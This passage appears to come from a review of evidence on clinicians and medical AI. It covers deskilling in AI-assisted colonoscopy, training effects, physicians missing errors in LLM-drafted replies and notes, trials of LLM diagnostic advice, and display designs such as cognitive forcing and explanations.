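The percentages in the dispute also exaggerate the difference. Okumura and colleagues give rates of 4.6% without AI and 3.0% with it for high-grade adenomas, and 1.8% and 0.7% for cancers. The corresponding counts are 79 and 72 adenomas, and 31 and 16 cancers. Each group had 2,356 patients, but the percentages appear to be shares of the growths found, about 1,700 without AI and 2,400 with it. Finding more small polyps lowers the share that are dangerous, even if doctors miss no dangerous ones.

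Per patient, the rates of high-grade adenomas are nearly equal, at 3.4% and 3.1%. Cancer rates still differ about twofold, at 1.3% and 0.7%, but the p-value rises from 0.001 to about 0.03. This is weak evidence for distraction, but worth taking seriously because the finding is cancer.

### How deskilling can make AI look better

Many trials of colonoscopy software compare examinations with and without AI by the same doctors. If using the AI has made those doctors worse without it, the comparison group finds fewer adenomas and the software appears more useful than it is:

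measured benefit = true benefit + loss of unassisted performance

According to eWeek's *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers*, the Polish doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI. That was 2.9 percentage points above their unassisted rate at the time, but 3.1 points below their rate before the software arrived. The six-point gap between these two baselines is the fall in unassisted detection. The software's true benefit is measured against the earlier rate, unless the fall came from a change in patients, in which case the unassisted rate at the time is the better baseline.

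Randomly assigning patients doesn't solve this problem, because it doesn't restore the doctors' earlier habits. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they didn't. We don't know how much of that eight-point difference comes from a weakened comparison group. Zhou points out that finding out would require checking whether the doctors working without AI in each trial had used it before.

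A study by the US Veterans Health Administration largely avoids the problem because it compared whole facilities. Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, report that adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 randomly selected facilities that received the devices, and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 facilities without them. The difference between the two changes is 4.9 points, and deskilling cannot have inflated it if the comparison doctors had no AI. The gain is smaller than in the pooled trials, which is consistent with deskilling having inflated the trial results, but the veterans' doctors also started from higher detection rates and did not always use the software.

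The study provides almost no evidence about unassisted examinations. The researchers had no record of when doctors turned the software on, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. If doctors used it for 80% of patients and detection in the other 20% fell by six points, as it did in Poland, that fall would lower the overall rate by only 1.2 points. A rise of about seven points in the assisted examinations would still produce the observed overall rate. Dominitz and colleagues therefore conclude that the effect on doctors' own skills "remains undetermined".

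### Trainees

Experienced endoscopists learned to find polyps before the software existed, but a trainee may never have searched a bowel without it. In an interview about the veterans' study, Dominitz asked whether trainees would learn to look for green boxes instead of polyps. Calafiore (2026) reports in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* that an editorial published with the study warned that AI could be a crutch, hiding a lack of skill until someone takes it away.

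Randomised trials have not tested whether doctors who work with AI lose skills or fail to acquire them. Altal and colleagues pooled five trials with 3,158 patients, in which the doctors were trainees or relatively inexperienced. With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 17% more patients (95% confidence interval 7% to 29%), but their detection of advanced adenomas did not increase. All five trials measured detection while the software was on, and none tested the doctors afterwards without it.

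*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later unassisted work of three Polish doctors who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. Each had completed at least 500 supervised colonoscopies during training. In their first 1,000 unassisted examinations afterwards, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also found more sessile polyps, which are flatter and harder to see (12.5% against 7.1%).

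This is the opposite of what we would expect if AI had kept the trainees from learning. Orzeszko and colleagues think that frequent alerts taught the trainees to inspect the bowel carefully. Those trainees did spend about a minute longer on withdrawal, though withdrawal times were missing for 38% of examinations. The bigger weakness is that the study compares only six doctors. Including 6,000 patients makes the confidence intervals narrow, but it can't show whether AI training or personal talent caused the difference. Even if all three AI-trained doctors had outperformed the other three, chance alone would produce that ranking one time in 20, because there are 20 ways to divide six doctors into two groups of three. The study was also retrospective, and the trainees were not randomly assigned.

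Studies of radiology residents reach different conclusions, partly because they use AI in different ways. In *Learning from the machine*, eight residents looked for five kinds of abnormality on chest X-rays. After 150 X-rays, the researchers divided the residents into two groups of similar ability. One group read the next 200 X-rays with AI as a second reader, and the other read them alone. The researchers concluded that AI assistance was not an effective way to learn.

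*Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes another small trial, in which 12 residents learned to classify breast ultrasound images. Those who studied with a computer's help scored 52 on average afterwards, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. A field experiment by He, Li and colleagues (2025) with 336 medical students diagnosing lung cancer also found that training with AI improved accuracy. Students who had AI both in training and during diagnosis did best. A teaching aid can give feedback on a learner's own attempt, whereas software that marks every abnormality during routine work may remove the need to make one.

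*Upskilling or deskilling?* (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which eight residents scored lung damage on 150 X-rays from COVID-19 patients, 50 without AI, 50 with AI on request and 50 with AI always on screen. With AI, the residents made smaller errors and agreed more with one another, and they resisted its larger mistakes. They did not score images without AI afterwards, so the experiment did not test whether they had gained or lost skill, and their improvement could have disappeared once the AI was removed.

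Reviews of the wider literature do little to settle the matter. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* pooled four trials of AI aids for imaging diagnosis and found no clear effect on clinical skills, though the evidence was of very low certainty. *Comparison of artificial intelligence assisted training and traditional learning paths* reviewed 12 trials of simulation training. AI-assisted teaching was better than traditional teaching for surgical and other invasive procedures, where software can give feedback on each movement, but not for assessment and diagnosis.

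### Experiments outside medicine

Researchers in other fields have more often tested people after taking the AI away. Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people fraction problems and let one group use AI for the first 12. That group solved more problems while it had the AI, but afterward it solved fewer and skipped more than people who had never had it.

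The skipping is a sign of reduced effort, and it appeared within a single session, far too soon for a skill to decay. Part of the gap in this first experiment may have come from how participants were screened. The researchers excluded people who could not do basic fractions, but someone in the AI group could have passed that check by copying the AI's answers. Liu and colleagues ran a second experiment to address this.

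Other experiments looked at learning. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students who practised mathematics with an unrestricted AI did better during practice than students who practised without AI, but worse in a later test without it. A version of the AI designed as a tutor largely prevented the harm. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a study of 52 novice programmers by Shen and Tamkin, in which those who worked with AI understood the code less well than those who worked without it, especially if they used the AI passively.

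These experiments are good evidence that AI can reduce effort and hinder learning, but poor evidence of how much it does so in hospitals. Residents have years of supervised practice and an examination to pass, and doctors have stronger reasons to persist with a patient's case than volunteers have to persist with fraction problems.

### What clinicians fear

ThePrint reports a 2026 survey of American healthcare workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills through over-reliance on AI. Concern was less common among clinicians asked about one tool they used. In the veterans' study, a quarter of the 124 endoscopists surveyed were concerned about over-reliance.

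Clinicians often worry most about those still to be trained. One clinician interviewed for *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, a study about computer-read electrocardiograms, feared that doctors would "stop practising interpretation". The New York Times' *Are AI tools making doctors worse at their jobs?* (2025) reports that some medical schools have considered banning AI in students' first years.

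Surveys show how many doctors fear losing their skills, but doctors may be unable to tell whether they have lost any. In the veterans' survey, 40% of endoscopists thought the software had made no difference to their detection rate, although rates at their facilities had risen by about four percentage points. Doctors who don't notice a gain of that size probably wouldn't notice an equal loss.

### Skills that doctors could give up

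Some loss of skill may be acceptable. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, call the process "skill reallocation". If software reliably checks every frame of video for polyps, the doctor can concentrate on exposing hidden parts of the bowel and deciding what to do about each polyp. They compare this with calculators and autopilots, and argue that reallocation becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills staff need when the software is unavailable or wrong.

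The calculator is a weak comparison for AI decision support because its answers are so rarely wrong that nobody needs to check them by hand. The autopilot is a closer one, but in their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues cite research in which heavy use of automation weakened pilots' manual flying skills.

Whether clinicians can safely lose a skill depends on what else they need it for. Endoscopists need to recognise polyps to judge whether the software has marked a real one, and to find growths that the software handles less well. In the veterans' study, AI did not improve the detection of sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that can also become cancer. Polyp recognition is therefore a poor skill to let lapse, even where the software is better at it on average.

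Estimating a child's bone age from an X-ray may be a better skill to let go. The task is narrow, and if the tool fails, a hospital can usually wait for a repair or ask another hospital for help. But Urbanside's radiologists already struggled to judge their bone-age tool when it disagreed with them, and someone who had never learned the method would struggle more. A hospital that let the skill go would need another way to catch errors, such as regular checks by a few specialists who had kept it.

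*Radiology Training Faces an AI Skills Shift*, a summary of a 2026 journal article, recommends protecting interpretation, clinical judgement and independent reasoning, and leaving tasks to AI when it does them more reliably. That advice is hard to apply in radiology because interpreting images is the task the software is taking on.

By a rough calculation, AI improves average detection as long as fewer than 45% of examinations take place without it (4.9 ÷ (4.9 + 6.0)). This assumes that AI raises detection by 4.9 percentage points when it is on, and that its use lowers detection by six points when it is off. Even a loss as large as the Polish one could therefore be worth accepting in a hospital where the software almost always works. But the 4.9-point gain was measured in American veterans. In the Polish figures, detection with AI was lower than it had been before AI was introduced, so no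 amount of use would compensate for the loss. The calculation also counts every adenoma equally, and most of the additional ones found with AI may be harmless.

### A trial that could tell the processes apart

A trial would have to randomly assign doctors, because a doctor's exposure to AI can't be undone. Researchers could measure experienced endoscopists without AI for several months, then assign each to a year of working without AI, with AI for every patient, or with AI on alternate days. All of them would then work without AI for six months.

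During those six months, researchers would track the adenoma detection rate and withdrawal time each week. On randomly chosen days, they would tell the doctor beforehand that an expert would review the video. This would give the doctor a strong reason to search hard without teaching them anything.

If skills had decayed, the doctors who had used AI for every patient would do worst, and those who had used it on alternate days would do better because they had kept practising. Expert review would make little difference, and recovery would take many examinations. If the doctors had only reduced their effort, detection would rise sharply on days with expert review and return to normal within weeks on other days. If Pedersen's suggestion is right, the alternate-day group's unassisted detection should fall during the year and recover soon after the AI is removed.

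A parallel trial in trainees could test whether AI prevents them from learning skills in the first place. Altal and colleagues propose randomly assigning trainees to train with or without AI, then testing them without it. The tests would cover serrated lesions and inspection technique as well as adenomas. A third group, given AI only after its first few hundred colonoscopies, would show whether early unaided practice protects trainees. If AI had prevented learning, trainees who had it from the first day would perform worse than the others even when they knew an expert was watching, and would improve only as they gained unaided experience.

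Such trials need to be large. Detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% with 80% power would take about 825 examinations in each group even if all doctors were equally good, but rates before AI ranged from 12% to 37% among Pedersen's six experienced endoscopists. Researchers would have to compare each doctor with their own earlier results and recruit dozens of doctors for each group. They would also need hospitals willing to withhold AI from some doctors for more than a year. The Veterans Health Administration had 97 facilities without the devices but has since decided to buy them for all its facilities.

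## Checking text and advice written by language models

Unlike a mark on an image, a paragraph from an LLM doesn't show a doctor where to look. One sentence may come from last month's blood test, another from a specialist's letter and a third from general medical knowledge. The doctor has to decide which sentences to check and where to check them.

An LLM's wording gives clinicians little help in spotting its errors. Image software often attaches a score to each mark, so a radiologist can treat a 12 differently from a 95, but an LLM can write a wrong sentence as smoothly as a right one. In a study by Umerenkov and colleagues, cited in *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians agreed with a diagnosis more often when an LLM explained it, although the explanations contained errors. Clinicians who edit AI-drafted notes seem to find the wording too confident. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging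 Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that when clinicians replaced wording, they added expressions of doubt more often than they removed them.

Omissions are also difficult to catch. When software fails to mark a cancer, the radiologist can still find it on the mammogram, but a clinician cannot find a fact missing from a letter by reading the letter alone.

### One drafted reply

Suppose that a woman who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, writes to her family doctor. An urgent care clinic has given her the antibiotic co-trimoxazole for a urinary infection, and she asks whether to keep taking her usual tablets. An LLM drafts this reply:

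> I'm sorry to hear you've been unwell. Please finish the antibiotic, drink plenty of fluids and keep taking your warfarin at 5 mg each evening. Call us if you develop a fever or back pain.

The warfarin dose in the LLM's reply is wrong. The warfarin clinic lowered it to 4 mg by phone last week, but nobody updated the medicine list, where the LLM found the old dose. The reply also leaves out a clotting test, which the patient needs within a few days if she stays on co-trimoxazole, because that drug strengthens the effect of warfarin and can cause serious bleeding.

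| | Wrong dose | Missing blood test |
|---|---|---|
| What in the draft prompts a check | The figure "5 mg" | Nothing |
| What the doctor must consult | The medicine list and the warfarin clinic's latest note | The patient's message for the antibiotic's name, a drug interaction reference (or memory), and the list of booked tests |
| How a quick check fails | The medicine list also says 5 mg | Checking the draft sentence by sentence turns up only the dose |

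To find the test missing from the draft reply, the doctor has to work out what a good reply would contain, which is most of the work of writing one. An experienced doctor who saw the two drug names together might think of the interaction at once, but the draft refers to one drug only as "the antibiotic".

### Planted errors in patient messages

In 2025, Biro and colleagues tested how well 20 primary care doctors from a hospital system in the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed AI-drafted replies to patient messages. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, each doctor saw 18 messages with drafted replies, which they could edit before "sending". Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of these, and only one doctor corrected all four. Yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% that they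 were safe to use.

At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each of the four faulty drafts, for a total of at least 52 misses. The average implies only about 53, so the drafts must have been about equally hard to catch. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that Biro's doctors caught omissions about as often as false statements, roughly a quarter to a third of each. This counts against the idea that people find omissions especially hard to spot. The doctors may have read the drafts for plausibility without opening the record, which would make a plausible false statement as hard to notice as an omission.

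Four drafts are a small sample, and no group wrote replies without AI, so we can't compare the missed errors with those doctors make by themselves. The harm from missed errors depends on what the drafts get wrong. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated oncology study in which about 7% of drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. If doctors missed two-thirds of those, nearly five dangerous replies in every 100 would reach patients, though doctors may catch dangerous advice more often than they caught the errors Biro planted.

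In real clinics, doctors have often avoided the problem by not using the drafts. In three early American pilots that Hu and colleagues reviewed, staff used 12% to 20% of the drafts, though in one pilot this later rose to 36%. In another study, doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading, took as long as before to reply and sent longer replies. A Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 conversations also concluded that drafts can add editing work, according to C4TBH's *ai drafts for patient portal replies may increase primary care clinician editing*.

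In *Editing with AI* (2025), Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues had nine ophthalmologists answer 144 questions about cataract surgery by writing from scratch, editing an LLM's draft directly or telling the LLM what to change. Giving instructions took less effort than direct editing but introduced errors. A doctor who has the LLM rewrite a draft has to check the whole text again, including sentences that were already correct.

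### Notes and summaries that clinicians sign

An AI scribe records a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician corrects and signs. At the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians tried one for two months in 2024 and assessed 356 of its drafts, usually on the day of the visit. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) report in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* that 18% of the drafts had omissions and 11.5% contained invented information.

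In 5.3% of the drafts, the physician found an error that could have caused serious harm if uncorrected. One draft told a patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. Another left out what a patient had said about weight loss and fatigue. At that rate, about 400 of the 7,545 notes from the pilot would have had such an error in the draft. The true number could be higher, because physicians judged the drafts from memory and would not have counted omissions of details they had forgotten.

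The physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 15% of notes unedited. Hospitals can easily collect such figures, but they are weak evidence of how carefully physicians checked the drafts. About two-thirds of the assessed drafts had no reported problem, so an unedited note may have been correct, and a physician who corrects a dangerous dose may change only one word.

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited newer products by running the same 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes. AI models searched the 565 resulting notes for errors, and two models then tried to refute each suspected error. At least one error survived this check in 31.3% of the notes. Clinicians reviewed samples of the surviving errors and upheld nearly all of those they reviewed. One scribe recorded half the prescribed dose of paracetamol, and two of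 the three described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls.

The 31.3% rate depends heavily on the standard of proof. When Fox and colleagues changed only the AI reviewers' instruction, from strict to lenient, the share of suspected errors the reviewers accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. The scribes also had no access to patient records, and access might have prevented some mistakes. Excluding invented identities and dates lowered the rate to 24.8%. No clinician signed these notes, so the audit could not measure how many errors would have remained after sign-off.

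Doctors also leave information out of the notes they write themselves. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports six omissions and one invented procedure in an audit of 50 AI drafts. When six physicians wrote the same notes by hand, they left out the items missing from the drafts 58% of the time. The invented procedure was a splint that nobody had applied. Of the six physicians who worked from that draft, five deleted the splint and the least experienced left it in.

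Studies comparing hospital summaries written by LLMs and physicians have had mixed results. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, a Dutch study, compared 292 pairs of summaries. Both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the LLM's. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, physicians revising accounts of hospital stays changed 31.5% of the text written by the LLM and 44.8% of the text written by their colleagues.

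Hospitals could ask another LLM to do the checking, but LLMs are worse at detecting omissions than false statements, a weakness that Biro's doctors did not show. Fox and colleagues gave AI checkers pairs of notes that differed by one error. The checkers scored the faulty note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was a false or altered statement, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50%. The checkers did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, as the doctor in the warfarin example has to do. Even so, the more sensitive of two such methods flagged only 37% of the notes with omissions, and it also wrongly flagged 6% of complete notes.

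### Diagnostic advice

A reviewer can check a note against a recording of what the patient said, but the recording can't confirm that a diagnosis is right. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reported the trial that first drew attention to this problem, which is now mainly of historical interest because it tested GPT-4 in late 2023. In the trial, 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Physicians scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it (adjusted difference 2 points, 95% confidence interval −4 to 8), while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

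The comparison with GPT-4 alone favoured the model in two ways. The researchers had refined the prompt they gave it, whereas the physicians wrote their own. The scoring also gave credit for listing findings for and against each diagnosis, which an LLM does at length and a hurried physician may do only in their head. The trial did not test how much either of these affected the results.

A 2025 trial of 58 physicians in Pakistan had a very different result. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports diagnostic reasoning scores of 71.4% with an LLM and 42.6% without, an adjusted difference of 27.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). The two groups took about the same time per case.

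Both groups had received the training, so the 27.5-point difference measures the effect of having the LLM. Physicians without an LLM also scored much lower than those in Goh's trial, which left more room for improvement. The LLM alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. Those physicians would have scored higher in this trial if they had agreed with the LLM more often, but in Qazi's trial, physicians with AI training did worse when the advice contained planted errors.

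In one trial, 92 physicians made treatment decisions in five written cases. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points and added about two minutes per case. According to *AI Consilium*, physicians using GPT-4 did not outperform GPT-4 alone in that trial or in Everett's later trial of collaborative workflows.

Newer models have been tested more often on their own than with clinicians. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* cites work by Brodeur and colleagues in which a model built for step-by-step reasoning outperformed physicians on several tests, some using real emergency department cases.

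### Two linked studies in Kenya

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, reverses the usual roles. The clinician writes the record, an LLM checks it, and the clinician then has to judge the LLM's criticism. The clinics' tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to review the record each time a clinician finishes a section such as the diagnosis or the list of medicines. A green signal means no concern, a yellow one means there is optional advice, and a red one opens a warning that the clinician must view before continuing.

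In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent physicians who read the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group, or about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits. But the tool also prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, and a physician reading the record may mistake better documentation for better care. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda ran the study with OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o.

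A randomised trial of an almost identical tool followed in the same network, and three researchers worked on both studies. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. Clinical officers train for a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, emergency care and harm from a missed diagnosis.

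Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the odds of failure were lower with AI, but the result was compatible with no effect (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, which is a reason for caution about the adjusted figure. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Experts rated the AI group's recorded diagnoses and treatment plans as better, which agrees with the earlier study but has the same weakness.

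Experts in the trial reviewed 1,000 outputs that had triggered red warnings and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinical officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered 71.6% of these decisions unjustified. Since so little of the advice was bad, most of the unjustified decisions must have concerned good advice. Some clinical officers may have had reasons missing from the record, such as a patient who could not pay for a test. Even so, under-reliance probably harmed these patients more than over-reliance did.

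### When review improves the output and when it worsens it

A reviewer improves an LLM's answers by correcting wrong ones and worsens them by rejecting right ones. By the team-accuracy formula applied earlier to mammograms, the reviewed answers are more accurate than the LLM's own only when

(1 − a) × A0 > a × (1 − A1)

A0 is the share of the LLM's wrong answers that the reviewer corrects, and 1 − A1 is the share of its right answers that the reviewer changes to wrong ones.

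Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, provide the numbers to test this. In their study, 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw an LLM's answer with its cited sources and could change their own. The published counts give this table:

| | Physician's final answer right | Physician's final answer wrong | Total |
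|---|---|---|---|
| **LLM right** | 577 | 67 | 644 |
| **LLM wrong** | 31 | 61 | 92 |
| **Total** | 608 | 128 | 736 |

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% alone to 82.6% with the LLM, but the LLM alone was right 87.5% of the time. The physicians corrected 34% of its wrong answers and replaced 10% of its right answers with wrong ones. To match the LLM's accuracy, they could have replaced only about 5% of its right answers, because it gave seven right answers for every wrong one.

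The condition gets stricter as models improve. If an LLM were right 98% of the time, a reviewer who fixed a third of its errors would have to make fewer than seven in every 1,000 right answers wrong to raise overall accuracy. But the formula gives every error equal weight, and a doctor who catches a fatal overdose has still helped the patient even if they also get several harmless details wrong.

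The pattern also appears outside medicine. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* describes Vaccaro and colleagues' review of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but slightly worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better.

The explanations and citations that accompany an LLM's advice can help reviewers check it or mislead them. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians were better at judging an LLM's advice when it set out its reasoning step by step than when it listed possible diagnoses. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians who had been right before receiving wrong advice from an LLM kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases when no citation seemed to support the advice, but in only 8 of 23 when one did.

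Doctors can also make an LLM's advice worse by including their own mistaken ideas in the prompt. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested 21 models on published cases. Adding a clinician's misleading thoughts to the case lowered the share of answers that included the right diagnosis by 5.4 percentage points on average, and by nearly 30 points for the worst-affected model. A doctor who wants an independent second opinion should therefore form a view first, as Sánchez recommends, but keep it out of the prompt.

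Review is most likely to help when the clinician knows something the LLM does not. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) examined clinicians' edits to AI-drafted notes from 30,000 consultations and estimated that more than 45% of the notes contained at least one edit that the LLM's source material did not support. The estimate is rough, because it relies on an automatic tagger whose accuracy one expert checked on only 20 consultations. Some edits may be mistakes, but others presumably record what the clinician saw or felt during an examination and never said aloud. Trials such as Goh's use written cases, in which the doctor and the LLM read the same text, so the doctor has no chance to use this kind of knowledge.

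## Designing the display and the order of work

Whether clinicians notice the software's mistakes may depend on when they see its output and what the screen shows beside it. Designers can change the timing and the display without altering the underlying model.

Researchers have tested few such changes on clinicians. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of what makes AI advice more or less useful, each with at least 30 participants. Only two took place in real clinics, and in 12 the researchers controlled the answers of a simulated AI. The most consistent findings were that clinicians' prior attitudes to AI influenced how much advice they accepted, and that wrong advice made them less accurate. A designer can't directly change either of these factors. Tests of explanations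 gave conflicting results, and only one or two studies examined the order of work or displays of certainty.

### Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's

A clinician who sees advice early may anchor on it. Writing down an opinion first should weaken this effect, because the clinician then has a reason to look again if the advice differs. The MASAI trial applied the same idea to errors of omission by hiding the software's marks until the radiologist had finished an initial search.

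Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared the two orders in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. Seventy American physicians had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases using a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to compare its reasoning with the physician's. Twenty-seven physicians saw the model's opinion before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, pasted the case and their answers into the program, and could then revise their answers.

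| Way of working | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physician with ordinary reference sources | 75% |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, and the trial was too small to reliably detect a difference of less than about 10 points. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would most affect a patient, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

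This does not show that anchoring is harmless. The model was better at these cases than physicians working without it, so moving towards its opinion usually helped. The researchers planted no errors, and a trial with planted errors could give the opposite result.

The model may also have done worse when it went second, because it anchored on the physician's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had answered first, even though the researchers had told the model to disregard those answers, compared with 3% when the model had answered first. It would be more reliable for the program to store the physician's answers and send the model only the case.

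Answering before consulting the AI took physicians about a minute longer per case, though this difference was not statistically significant. Consulting the AI afterwards improved the score for diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. No group took a second look without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from looking at the case again.

Everett and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to the instructions they gave the model, since physicians in Goh's earlier trial gained little from ordinary GPT-4 on the same cases. But 32% of Goh's participants had never used generative AI, compared with 8% of Everett's, and neither trial compared the two versions of the model directly.

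Other evidence on accuracy also favours showing the advice early. The only study of order in the review by Jackson and colleagues found that clinicians performed better when they saw the AI's recommendation first. The argument for having clinicians form an opinion first is therefore that it might help them catch rare errors and keep their skills in practice, but these studies tested neither. Recording that first opinion also lets a hospital count how often clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's advice.

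### Forcing people to think

Asking for an opinion first is a form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick judgement at the moment of decision. Clinicians already use other forms, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three designs meant to make people think before accepting an AI's advice. Some participants had to answer before seeing the advice, others had to wait 30 seconds for it, and others had to click a button to see it. The 199 participants were online volunteers, not clinicians. They looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI gave wrong advice on a quarter of the questions.

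| Condition | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Right ingredient on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Advice and explanation shown at once | 8% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 57% |

Forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy that wrong advice had cost, and it hardly changed overall accuracy. The participants must therefore have done worse when the AI was right. Their accuracy on those questions can be estimated by subtracting the contribution of the questions on which it was wrong:

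shown at once: (56% − 0.25 × 8%) ÷ 0.75 = 72%

cognitive forcing: (57% − 0.25 × 27%) ÷ 0.75 = 67%

Forcing appears to have replaced some errors of commission with under-reliance. If it always raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by five when the AI was right, it would improve overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than about 21% of the time (5 ÷ 24). With an AI that was wrong 5% of the time, overall accuracy would fall by about four points, and forcing would cause about five new errors for each one it prevented. The five-point loss is a rough estimate and could partly be due to chance, and a hospital might accept several small mistakes to prevent one dangerous one.

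Buçinca and colleagues also report a trade-off, in that participants who liked and trusted a design less did better when the AI was wrong. However, average ratings for trust and liking did not differ significantly between the forcing designs and those that showed the advice immediately. Participants did find the forcing designs more complex.

The benefit depended partly on how much participants enjoyed effortful thinking. Among those who enjoyed it, forcing raised accuracy from 2% to 11% when the advice was wrong and they also had to choose the best replacement ingredient. Among the others, accuracy rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

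A 30-second wait for each of 100 patients would add 50 minutes to the day of a breast radiologist at Urbanside, and the radiologist might not spend that time thinking about the mammograms.

### Explanations

An explanation is supposed to reveal flawed reasoning so that the clinician can reject the conclusion. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a 2023 study, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, using a model they had deliberately biased. Clinicians from hospitals in 13 American states reviewed written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

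| AI assistance | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73.0% |
| Standard model | 75.9% |
| Standard model with explanations | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% |
| Biased model with explanations | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11 percentage points. Explanations reduced that loss by about two points, which was not statistically significant. Two-thirds of the clinicians did not know that AI could be systematically biased against some groups of patients, so many may not have known what to look for.

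Other results are mixed. Jackson and colleagues reviewed 13 studies of how explanations affect performance. Five found an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to follow wrong advice. One of the five favourable studies, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, tested only correct advice, so anything that made people more likely to follow advice would have looked beneficial.

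Even when an AI's prediction helps clinicians, explaining it may add little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also received an explanation of which parts of the image had influenced the prediction. The second increase was not statistically significant.

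These results fit the argument that an explanation helps only if it makes checking easier. A clinician has good reason to check an output when

chance that it is wrong × chance that a check would reveal this × harm avoided > effort of checking

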